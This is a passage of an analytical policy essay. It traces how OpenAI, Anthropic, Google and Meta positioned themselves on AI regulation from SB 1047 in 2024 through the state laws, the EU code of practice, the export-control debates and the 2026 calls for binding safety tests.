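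The ban on release resembles the last promise in Seoul. In a press release summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener likewise described the bill as formalising safety tests that the developers had already promised. The main difference is that the pledge let a company judge for itself whether a risk was intolerable, while the bill would let a court decide, perhaps after a disaster, that the company had been careless. A developer that fully intended to keep its pledge could still fear such a ruling.

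### Google, Meta and OpenAI against the bill

*Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) reports that for months the largest companies left public opposition to trade groups such as TechNet. Google and Meta sent their own letters in June, as the bill advanced with little resistance from legislators. A forecaster would have been wrong to read their earlier silence as neutrality.

Google's letter, from its AI policy head Alice Friend, argued that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* also quotes Google as warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. (A news report in ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta.)

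One of the two main arguments in Meta's letter of 25 June was that the bill demanded compliance with standards that did not exist. "There are no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing it contemplated, Meta wrote, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Yet five weeks earlier, Meta had promised in Seoul to test for severe risks and to set thresholds that would, in principle, let outsiders assess whether they had been breached. If the science was too immature for a legal standard, nobody could check Meta's pledge either.

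Meta's other argument, about open release, was stronger. Under the bill, the original developer kept some responsibility for copies that other people modified, unless the modifier spent more than $10 million on computing power to do it. The August amendments limited the developer's responsibility to harm that its own model had caused or materially enabled, and required it to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. Meta would still have had to take reasonable care over what other people might do with a model that it could not recall.

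OpenAI sent its letter on 21 August, after the amendments (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the aim of safe development but argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models. He wrote that weapons risks are a matter of national security and that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them. States would dilute that expertise, he argued, by competing for the same few specialists. He also feared that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their race with China.

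Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is slightly unfair, since Kwon objected to giving state bodies authority over weapons risks. But he did not argue that any of the required precautions was mistaken or too expensive.

Kwon also repeated a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a California member of Congress, that companies might leave the state or withhold their models there. Wiener countered such warnings by pointing to 2018, when technology companies predicted an exodus if California passed its privacy law. "We passed it. That did not happen," he told start-up founders, according to LAist.

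### Anthropic before and after the amendments

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong precautions. Anthropic wanted companies to choose their own precautions, publish them, and share liability if poor ones contributed to a catastrophe.

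This arrangement makes good use of what developers know, but liability deters less than it should, because a catastrophe on the scale the bill described could cost more than a company is worth. A company would also pay for poor precautions only after a catastrophe had happened. Anthropic did accept that the state should be able to act earlier if a danger was imminent or a company had lied about its precautions.

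Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin described the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. Comparing the overview with Anthropic's letter and the amended text shows how much Anthropic obtained.

| Issue | Earlier bill | Anthropic's request | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties before harm | Large fines possible without any harm | Only for breaking or lying about a safety protocol, or for imminent danger | Fines on developers only for actual harm or an imminent threat, though courts could still order a company to stop |
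| New regulator | A Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished, but an existing agency would write guidance and binding audit rules |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | Judge "reasonable care" partly by the quality of the protocol | Adopted |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Delete | Required |
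| Uniform prices for computing and models | Required | Delete | Deleted |

Amodei judged the amended bill "halfway" between the original and what Anthropic had asked for. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) stopped just short of endorsing it, writing that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. A few days later, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, went a little further and said California should probably pass the bill.

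Anthropic was less accommodating about the bill's whistleblower protections than its general position suggests. These covered employees who told the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk, even if their employer had broken no law. LAist notes that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the protections in their letters. Anthropic asked legislators to limit them to reports of false statements or of breaches of a company's own protocol, and in August it still called them "overly expansive". Officials depend on developers for information about unreleased models, so Anthropic's proposal would have narrowed one of the few ways officials could learn of a danger without the developer's consent.

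### The veto

The state Senate passed the original bill by 32 votes to 1 in May and the amended version by 30 to 9 in late August, so opposition there grew even though the amendments had made the bill milder. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and for imposing strict standards on large models even for basic tasks.

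Newsom's reasons don't fit well with the companies' arguments. The companies complained that the bill demanded too much, while his point about small models implies a law that covers more developers, including some of the start-ups that opponents said they were protecting. He also rejected OpenAI's central claim, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. The veto gave opponents the outcome they wanted, but it is weaker evidence that their arguments persuaded him, since he had been warning against over-regulation since May, before Google and Meta sent their letters.

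### Did the opponents work for a federal law?

A developer that sincerely wanted one national rule instead of fifty would likely back a federal bill with comparable duties, or at least describe one. In its letter, OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it supported. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have established in law the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models with their developers' consent. The CREATE AI Act would have given researchers access to computing power, and the third bill would have funded AI education. None of them would have required a frontier developer to do anything to make its models safer, and Congress passed none of them before its session ended in January 2025.

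In April 2024 four senators, led by Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, published a more demanding proposal, a framework that would require developers of the most powerful models to get a licence before release. Altman had asked the Senate for something close to this a year earlier, but Kwon did not mention the framework. The omission is partly excusable because the framework was only an outline at the time.

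SB 1047 would have yielded to any federal law that preempted it, and it required California's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with those of the federal institute. OpenAI could therefore have supported it as a stopgap until Congress acted. Anthropic took roughly that view in its August letter. It agreed that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but doubted that Congress would act in time, because it expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years.

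In the week the legislature passed SB 1047, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. Altman wrote that it was important for this testing to happen at the national level. In this case OpenAI acted on its stated preference for national action, but the agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no power to block a release.

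A preference for federal regulation explains even less of Google's and Meta's opposition to the bill. Google had opposed a dedicated federal regulator in 2023, so it was not objecting only to regulation by a state. Meta's complaint about missing benchmarks would have applied equally to a federal law.

OpenAI's record on international rules was even weaker that year. Kwon cited the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Seoul Declaration, all non-binding, as evidence that coordination was under way. On this evidence, OpenAI may really have preferred rules from a higher level of government, but it did little in 2024 to obtain a binding one. When a developer opposes a bill because it wants a different one, its statement deserves weight only if the developer names the other bill and works to get it passed.

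### A coalition of democracies instead of a world agency

Altman also changed what he wanted from international cooperation. In a Washington Post article on 25 July 2024, he described a choice between an AI future led by the United States and its allies and one led by authoritarian governments, with no third option. He called for a "U.S.-led global coalition of like-minded countries", which would need better security against theft, much more investment in data centres and power, and clear rules on exports and foreign investment.

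He still wanted global safety norms, and wrote that they would require continuing dialogue with China. But he now called the IAEA-style agency that OpenAI had proposed in 2023 "just one potential model" and suggested two others. Countries could link their AI safety institutes and set up an investment fund for those that followed democratic rules on AI, or they could copy ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet addresses. Neither alternative includes inspectors who could stop a company from releasing an AI model.

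In October, Amodei set out a more forceful version, which he called an "entente strategy", in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. Eventually, even its adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

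The agency proposed in 2023 would have restrained every developer above a threshold, including OpenAI, and would have needed China to join. The coalition would mainly restrain its rivals and would ask its own developers to go faster. Its controls on chip exports would reduce chip makers' sales, not those of Anthropic or OpenAI. Both proposals are therefore much weaker requests for binding limits on frontier developers than the 2023 plan. Altman's article supports step 2 on the commitment scale at most, down from step 5. Amodei had never campaigned for a world agency, so his essay was less of a reversal.

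A coalition could still grow into a wider agreement. Amodei compared his plan to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology, which led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957. But the Soviet Union helped found the IAEA while it was still America's rival, whereas Amodei expected adversaries to join only after they had fallen behind. That gives China a strong reason to refuse inspection in the meantime and build its own chips.

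The US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, so by the summer of 2024 both men were endorsing existing policy. This better fits the view that companies follow governments than the view that they lead them.

### What governments agreed to without being asked

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at their summit in California the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting, so both governments remained at step 1 in their bilateral talks.

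Developers had shown some interest in such contacts. Altman told a Beijing conference in June 2023 that cooperation with China on safety mattered. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic staff met Chinese experts privately in Geneva that July and October. These meetings came before the official one between the two governments, which no frontier developer is known to have requested.

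Three days after the Geneva talks, the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. The treaty requires countries to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among those that signed it when it opened for signature on 5 September. China did not take part in the negotiations.

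The convention applies its obligations directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country must address the risks but can choose whether to extend the treaty's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice later. The American government had pressed for private companies to be left out unless a country chose to include them. The treaty also excludes activities that protect national security and most research and development before release. A country could therefore ratify it without placing any new duty on a frontier developer, which makes the convention a poor example of step 4 even though it is binding. Frontier developers had not campaigned for the convention and had little reason to oppose it.

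In Lima on 16 November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time their two countries had said so together. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and the developers had not made it one of their public demands. The statement has no legal force and no means of verification. It was also easier to agree on than limits on AI development, because neither leader wanted to give up control of nuclear weapons to a machine or had to restrain a company.

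## 2025: competition with China displaces talk of international oversight

In March 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each told the White House what they wanted from its forthcoming AI Action Plan. None is known to have requested an international body with power over frontier developers, although OpenAI had proposed one less than two years earlier. The new administration had already made its views plain, so the submissions reflect what the companies thought the government would accept as well as what they wanted.

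### January and February

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January, his first day in office, which ended the duty to report safety tests. On the same day DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, released R1, a freely downloadable model that reasons through problems step by step. It came close to the best American reasoning models, apparently at much lower cost. A week later Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. On 23 January Trump ordered his officials to write a plan for keeping American "dominance" in AI, and on 6 February they invited public comments.

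France then hosted the third AI summit, in Paris, on 10 and 11 February. About 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding statement in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. Amodei also thought the summit had done too little about the risks, and called it a "missed opportunity".

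The companies wrote to the White House a month later, and some borrowed its language. OpenAI's submission, written by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2025), opened with a line from Trump's January order and quoted Vance in the first paragraph. Vance had said in Paris that international rules should foster AI and not strangle it, and in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google called for foreign rules to "foster the development of AI technology rather than stifle it". According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta's submission never used the word "safety", and Anthropic's used it only when referring to the AI Safety Institute.

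Altman had stopped pressing for a world agency by July 2024, when Biden was still president, so a wish to suit Trump does not fully explain the companies' change of position. Meta was also already making the case for beating China. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), published two months before R1, argued that the world would settle on one open standard for AI and that it should be American. Platformer points out that OpenAI and Meta both cited DeepSeek in support of policies they had wanted before most people had heard of it. DeepSeek gave the companies a better argument in Washington, but there is little sign that it changed what they were asking for.

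### Four submissions to the White House

The government published all the comments on 24 April. Anthropic (2025) had sent its comment on 6 March, a week before OpenAI and Google. Meta's comment is known mainly through Platformer and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

| Company | Preemption of state laws | Testing of models | Export controls | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
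| OpenAI | Yes, for companies that join a federal partnership | "Purely voluntary" | Keep China shut out, but sell more freely to most other countries | A compact among allies on supply chains and data centres, with no oversight of models |
| Google | Yes, for laws on frontier models | Voluntary, with other countries accepting the home government's tests | "Balanced" controls that burden American cloud companies less | Technical standards through existing organisations |
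| Anthropic | No request | Government capacity now, and a legal duty if the evidence warrants it | Tighter, including a ban on more chips | Agreements between governments to stop chip smuggling |
| Meta | Warned that differing state rules raise costs | Opposed restrictions on open models | None on open models | None reported |

Preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle frontier safety. That argument left open what OpenAI wanted the federal government to do. Lehane later proposed a voluntary federal partnership. Companies that joined would get help with security threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability, including from state laws on frontier models "(e.g., CA SB 1047)". The proposal would therefore have replaced a binding state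 rule with a voluntary federal arrangement, which is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because it wanted an equally strong law from Congress.

Lehane counted 781 state AI bills that year and argued that such laws help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. He has a point, since California would struggle to fine DeepSeek over a model that people can download from anywhere. But Congress would have the same trouble, so the argument also counts against federal safety laws.

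Anthropic was the only one of the four to accept that testing might need to be compulsory. It wrote that the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them, but that the government would first need people and secure computers capable of producing that evidence. Anthropic itself reported that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about making such weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. The company also expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel laureates as early as late 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's position reaches step 3 of the commitment scale only if its condition is met, and the company did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would decide.

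Google proposed an international norm of "home government" testing, under which a developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of national security tests and other countries would accept the results. This resembles the aviation model that Ho and colleagues described in 2023, except that the tests would be voluntary and no international body would check on each government. A country without a frontier developer would have to trust the US government's judgement of an American product. Still, governments that had agreed to accept each other's voluntary tests would find it easier to agree on compulsory ones later.

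The companies differed on export controls, roughly in line with their business interests. In its last week, the Biden administration had published the "diffusion rule", which divided the world into three tiers and capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Google, which rents out computing power around the world, complained that the rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, remove the caps on the top one, and move many more countries into it if they committed to "democratic AI principles".

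Anthropic asked for stricter export limits. Countries in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted that number reduced because smugglers could exploit it. It also asked the government to ban sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and to restrict exports of some trained models. The model restrictions would have hurt Meta, which releases its models openly, much more than Anthropic.

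The terms of the consultation make the replies harder to interpret. The administration had asked how to strengthen American dominance and avoid burdensome requirements, which discouraged anyone from proposing a new international regulator. Anthropic presented its worries about AI risk as national security questions. OpenAI may have left out the international agency it had once proposed only because it knew the idea was hopeless. If so, the omission would be poor evidence of OpenAI's beliefs, but it would still be useful to a forecaster as a sign that a well-informed company saw no chance of international oversight in the near future.

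The finished Action Plan, published on 23 July, included something each of them wanted. It encouraged open models, as Meta wished, and proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. It made the AI Safety Institute, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, responsible for evaluating frontier models for national security risks. It also criticised the UN and other international organisations for promoting burdensome regulation. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* noted that many of the recommendations matched the company's own submission, but said the country still needed strict export controls and a transparency standard for developers.

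### Altman's second answer on licensing

Altman testified before the Senate again on 8 May 2025, about two years after he had asked it to create an agency that would license powerful models. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, asked him how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

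Cruz's question implied that the EU's AI Act requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, which it does not. But the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 would have required such approval for the most capable models, so his answer rejected the central part of his own proposal. He now wanted a single federal framework with a "light touch", and said he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of state rules.

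Altman gave a reason when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether it was enough for the industry to regulate itself. He said no, some policy was good, but it was "easy for it to go too far", and he had grown more afraid of that as he had "learned more about how the world works". He did not explain what he had learned. After two years of watching legislators draft AI bills, he might sincerely have come to trust them less, or he might equally have found that regulation looked worse once it threatened his own products.

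The timing supports the less flattering reading. In 2023, one of Altman's suggested thresholds for requiring a licence was the ability to help create new biological agents. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, a similar though not identical capability. If Altman had still believed in the 2023 plan, he should have pressed his request more urgently as the models approached the threshold. Instead he withdrew it three months after OpenAI's report.

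### The ban on state laws

On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Cruz led the effort to pass the ban in the Senate, with the administration's support. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged senators to keep it. Forty state attorneys general and many Republican governors opposed it.

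Anthropic was the only leading developer to campaign openly against the proposed ban on state AI laws. Amodei wrote in the New York Times on 5 June that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so fast. He proposed a federal law that would require frontier developers to publish how they test for severe risks and what they do about them. He would accept federal preemption of state laws on the same subject only in exchange for this duty, whereas OpenAI had asked for preemption without any such duty.

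Supporters of the ban tried to save it by cutting it to five years and adding exceptions, but the compromise collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. That count overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* notes that the ban's supporters could not find 50 votes, which is a fairer measure. The budget process required only a simple majority, but a future attempt through an ordinary bill would probably need 60 votes.

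The companies' position was therefore a bad guide to the result. Some of the richest firms in the world wanted the ban, and the president's party controlled both chambers of Congress, but the firms still lost.

The industry kept pushing for federal preemption of state AI laws. In Axios' *Inside the AI race*, an interview sponsored by Meta, the company's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that legislators had introduced about 1,100 state AI bills in 2025. Most bills never become law, and few of these concerned frontier models. Late in the year, supporters again failed to get preemption through Congress. On 11 December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal them.

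### California and New York pass weaker laws

In 2025, California passed Scott Wiener's SB 53, a successor to SB 1047. It required the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. They also had to publish a safety report with each new frontier model, protect employees who warn of serious dangers, and report dangerous incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The state could fine them up to $1 million per violation.

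SB 53 left out the most demanding parts of SB 1047, including the annual audits and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The rest was close to what Anthropic had requested in 2024 and included the same 15-day deadline. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, saying that it preferred a federal law but that AI would not wait for "consensus in Washington". Newsom signed it three weeks later.

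This puts Anthropic firmly at step 3, but the endorsement cost it little money. The company already published a safety policy and reports on its models, and investors had just valued it at $183 billion, so a $1 million fine would be trivial. Making these practices mandatory would mainly affect rivals that did less.

The endorsement hurt Anthropic more politically than financially. Transformer reports that in October David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation. He later denied that the White House was targeting Anthropic, but listed many ways it had offended the administration. A company that wanted only good publicity would have had reason to avoid a quarrel with a government that was both its customer and its regulator. The endorsement is therefore better evidence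 of sincerity than the small fines alone would suggest.

OpenAI took a different approach to the same legislation. In August, Lehane wrote to Newsom and suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. This would have spared companies from repeating similar paperwork, and it would also have let them satisfy a binding state law with a voluntary agreement.

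New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried publicly that the bill was too broad and could burden smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it largely on California's model and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The rewritten act still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and again asked for a federal law.

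Both states weakened their frontier safety bills before passing them, which won over some developers. This fits the view that companies endorse a rule once it seems likely to pass and would burden them little. Anthropic's early support for SB 53 fits that view less well, because Newsom had vetoed the last such bill and could have vetoed this one.

### What developers signed in Europe

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. They are worded so broadly that a developer might not know exactly how to comply. Independent experts therefore drew up a three-chapter code of practice for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July.

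- **Transparency.** A signatory documents each model, including how it was trained and how much energy it used, and gives the information to regulators and to businesses that build on the model.
- **Copyright.** It respects websites' machine-readable requests not to copy their content, takes steps to prevent its models from reproducing protected works, and handles complaints.
- **Safety and security.** This chapter covers only the most capable models. A signatory writes a safety framework, tests for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and normally brings in independent evaluators. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and tells it about serious incidents, within as little as two days for the gravest.

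Companies had to obey the Act whether or not they signed. Signatories could show compliance in a recognised way, while a company that refused would have to prove it some other way and could expect more questions. The Commission could not issue fines until August 2026, and models already on the market had until 2027 to conform.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, along with about 20 other firms. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said other parts of the code and the Act were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far. No major Chinese developer signed.

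Meta refused altogether. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," Kaplan wrote on 18 July. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty, went well beyond the Act, and would hold back both frontier models in Europe and the European businesses that wanted to build on them. The complaint that the code went beyond the Act had some basis. The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks, for instance, but gives less detail than the code about when they must bring in outside evaluators. The claim about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that rejects the code has less guidance about what the Commission will accept. As with licensing in 2023, Meta's open releases also gave it a commercial reason to object.

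Neither signing nor refusing had serious consequences for a company, because the Act's duties applied either way. The signatures are therefore not good evidence that OpenAI or Google supported binding rules. In March Google had asked the US government to oppose foreign "regulatory checkpoints" on model development. When it announced in July that it would sign, it warned that the Act and the code risked slowing AI in Europe. It signed anyway to keep access to a large market on predictable terms.

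That matters more for forecasting than the companies' enthusiasm does. The EU, a supranational body, now set safety rules for most of the leading American developers, which made it the nearest thing to international oversight in 2025. The arrangement did not depend on developers wanting it, because the EU controlled access to its market. A larger group of countries could in principle do the same.

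### Binding limits for a rival

In 2025 Anthropic did argue for strict, legally binding limits that reach across borders, but on China's access to chips rather than on Anthropic itself. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that access to advanced chips and the machines that make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and their makers probably produced a hundred times as many.

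He urged the government to keep advanced chips out of China, including Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip in the same family as the H20. He wanted American allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking equipment and to stop servicing machines already in Chinese factories. He also asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to frontier models across the industry, because a company that cannot buy chips can still rent them or use an American model over the internet.

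Anthropic had already adopted that last rule itself. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they were based. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Few statements by developers in 2025 cost them as much, so it is reasonable to believe that Anthropic meant what it said about China.

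In an interview with ChinaTalk's Schneider soon after R1 came out, Amodei had explained how he reconciled this with his worries about safety. He argued that neither the United States nor China could risk slowing down if they were level, but that a two-year lead would let the United States spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. Export controls appealed to him because they would widen the lead by holding China back, whereas speeding up at home would leave less time for caution.

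A lead over China helps safety only if American companies use the extra time for safety work, and they also compete with each other. Amodei partly acknowledged this gap in the argument and answered that Congress could bind them all with one law. Congress had passed no such law, and without one a two-year lead over DeepSeek would not stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from racing each other. The case for export controls as a safety measure therefore depends on domestic rules that most of the industry was resisting at the time.

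Support for these controls could arguably count as support for international rules, because the controls have legal force and penalties and work only if several countries cooperate. In March Anthropic had also proposed what would formally be binding agreements between states about AI hardware. Countries at high risk of chip smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the United States before they could host more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would require them to align their export rules with Washington's and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

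Even so, support for export controls should not count, because they restrict who may buy equipment, not how developers build or release AI. China did not consent to them and gets nothing in return, and they do not limit what American developers build. The clearest evidence is Chhabra's testimony, in which he proposed "a common set of voluntary standards" for developers in America and allied countries. At first, these would only urge developers to test models before release and publish the results. Anthropic thus backed compulsory rules for its rivals in China and voluntary ones among allies, which puts it at step 2 internationally. Its support for SB 53 keeps its overall score at 3.

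The history of nuclear controls suggests how chip controls and an AI treaty might be connected. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed a group to restrict sales of nuclear technology. This slowed the spread of weapons, but the group was separate from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered countries something in exchange for accepting inspectors. Chip controls could play a similar role in AI. They might give the United States something to trade for Chinese consent to a treaty, or convince Beijing that any American proposal is meant to keep China behind.

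Amodei doubted that a treaty with China was realistic, but he told Schneider that it was still worth trying and that such agreements might make things "10% safer". He thought truly compelling evidence that AI threatened every country could change the situation, and he told people who wanted a pause that producing it should be their first task. He was in effect predicting that a shared shock would move both governments, rather than a company's arguments.

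The US government did not follow Anthropic even on chips. It blocked sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again in July. In May it scrapped the diffusion rule that Anthropic had wanted to tighten. On 8 December, six days after Chhabra had warned against selling the H200 to China, Trump announced that he would permit the sales in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

### The American position at the United Nations

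By the time of Chhabra's testimony, the US government had also ruled out the broader international oversight that OpenAI had proposed in 2023. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make binding rules. On 24 September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI".

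No frontier developer publicly objected. Two days earlier, more than 200 prominent people had called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, but their companies did not sign.

Trump supported at least one form of international verification. On 23 September he told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by building "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention's members had failed for decades to agree on inspections. Although his administration was prepared to use AI to monitor other countries' compliance with a treaty, it would not accept one that subjected American AI to foreign checks.

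## January to August 2026: developers ask for binding tests

On 19 February 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the AI summit in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI, and he suggested a body like the IAEA to coordinate the effort. Five days later a new version of Anthropic's safety policy took effect, which dropped the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. By the middle of June both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted Congress to make safety tests compulsory.

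### A speech in Delhi and a dropped promise

In 2024 Altman called the idea of an agency "just one potential model", and in 2025 OpenAI left it out of its submission to the White House. In Delhi he raised the idea again and warned against centralising AI in one company or country, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that he also predicted that by 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than exists outside them.

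Altman's request for an international regulator had almost no chance of success. Kratsios rejected global governance outright at the same summit, and Brookings concluded that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal structures. Altman therefore risked little by asking, and the positions OpenAI put in writing once Washington was ready to act are better evidence of what it wanted.

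Anthropic's promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Under the version of 24 February, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June, Amodei wrote that if a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements in such a policy, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list.

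That reason justifies shortening a checklist, but a promise to stop doesn't need a checklist. Jared Kaplan's explanation, that competitors were racing ahead, fits the change better. The change is also more informative than Altman's speech, because it altered what a company would do. If a developer won't stop alone but thinks it may one day need to stop, it has to hope for a rule that stops every developer.

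### From transparency to testing

Amodei's essay explains why Anthropic had not asked for such a rule earlier. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws such as SB 53, which would give legislators evidence for a more precise law later. By June 2026 Amodei thought this evidence existed, chiefly in the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

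Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a 14 May paper on competition with China, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could presumably find flaws just as quickly.

Anthropic was also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. *When AI Builds Itself*, also from June, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company measured this itself, and writing code is only part of AI research. Anthropic called for an option to slow development down, a smaller request than asking anyone to slow down.

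The American government changed course in the same weeks. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the administration had taken a laissez-faire approach until Mythos scared it. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. On 2 June Trump signed his order on voluntary access and OpenAI published its plan for a federal law. Because these two steps came on the same day, it is more likely that Mythos prompted both than that one prompted the other.

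The order was milder than most descriptions of it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order does not directly mention testing. It sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered", and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing or clearance.

### Two plans for a federal law

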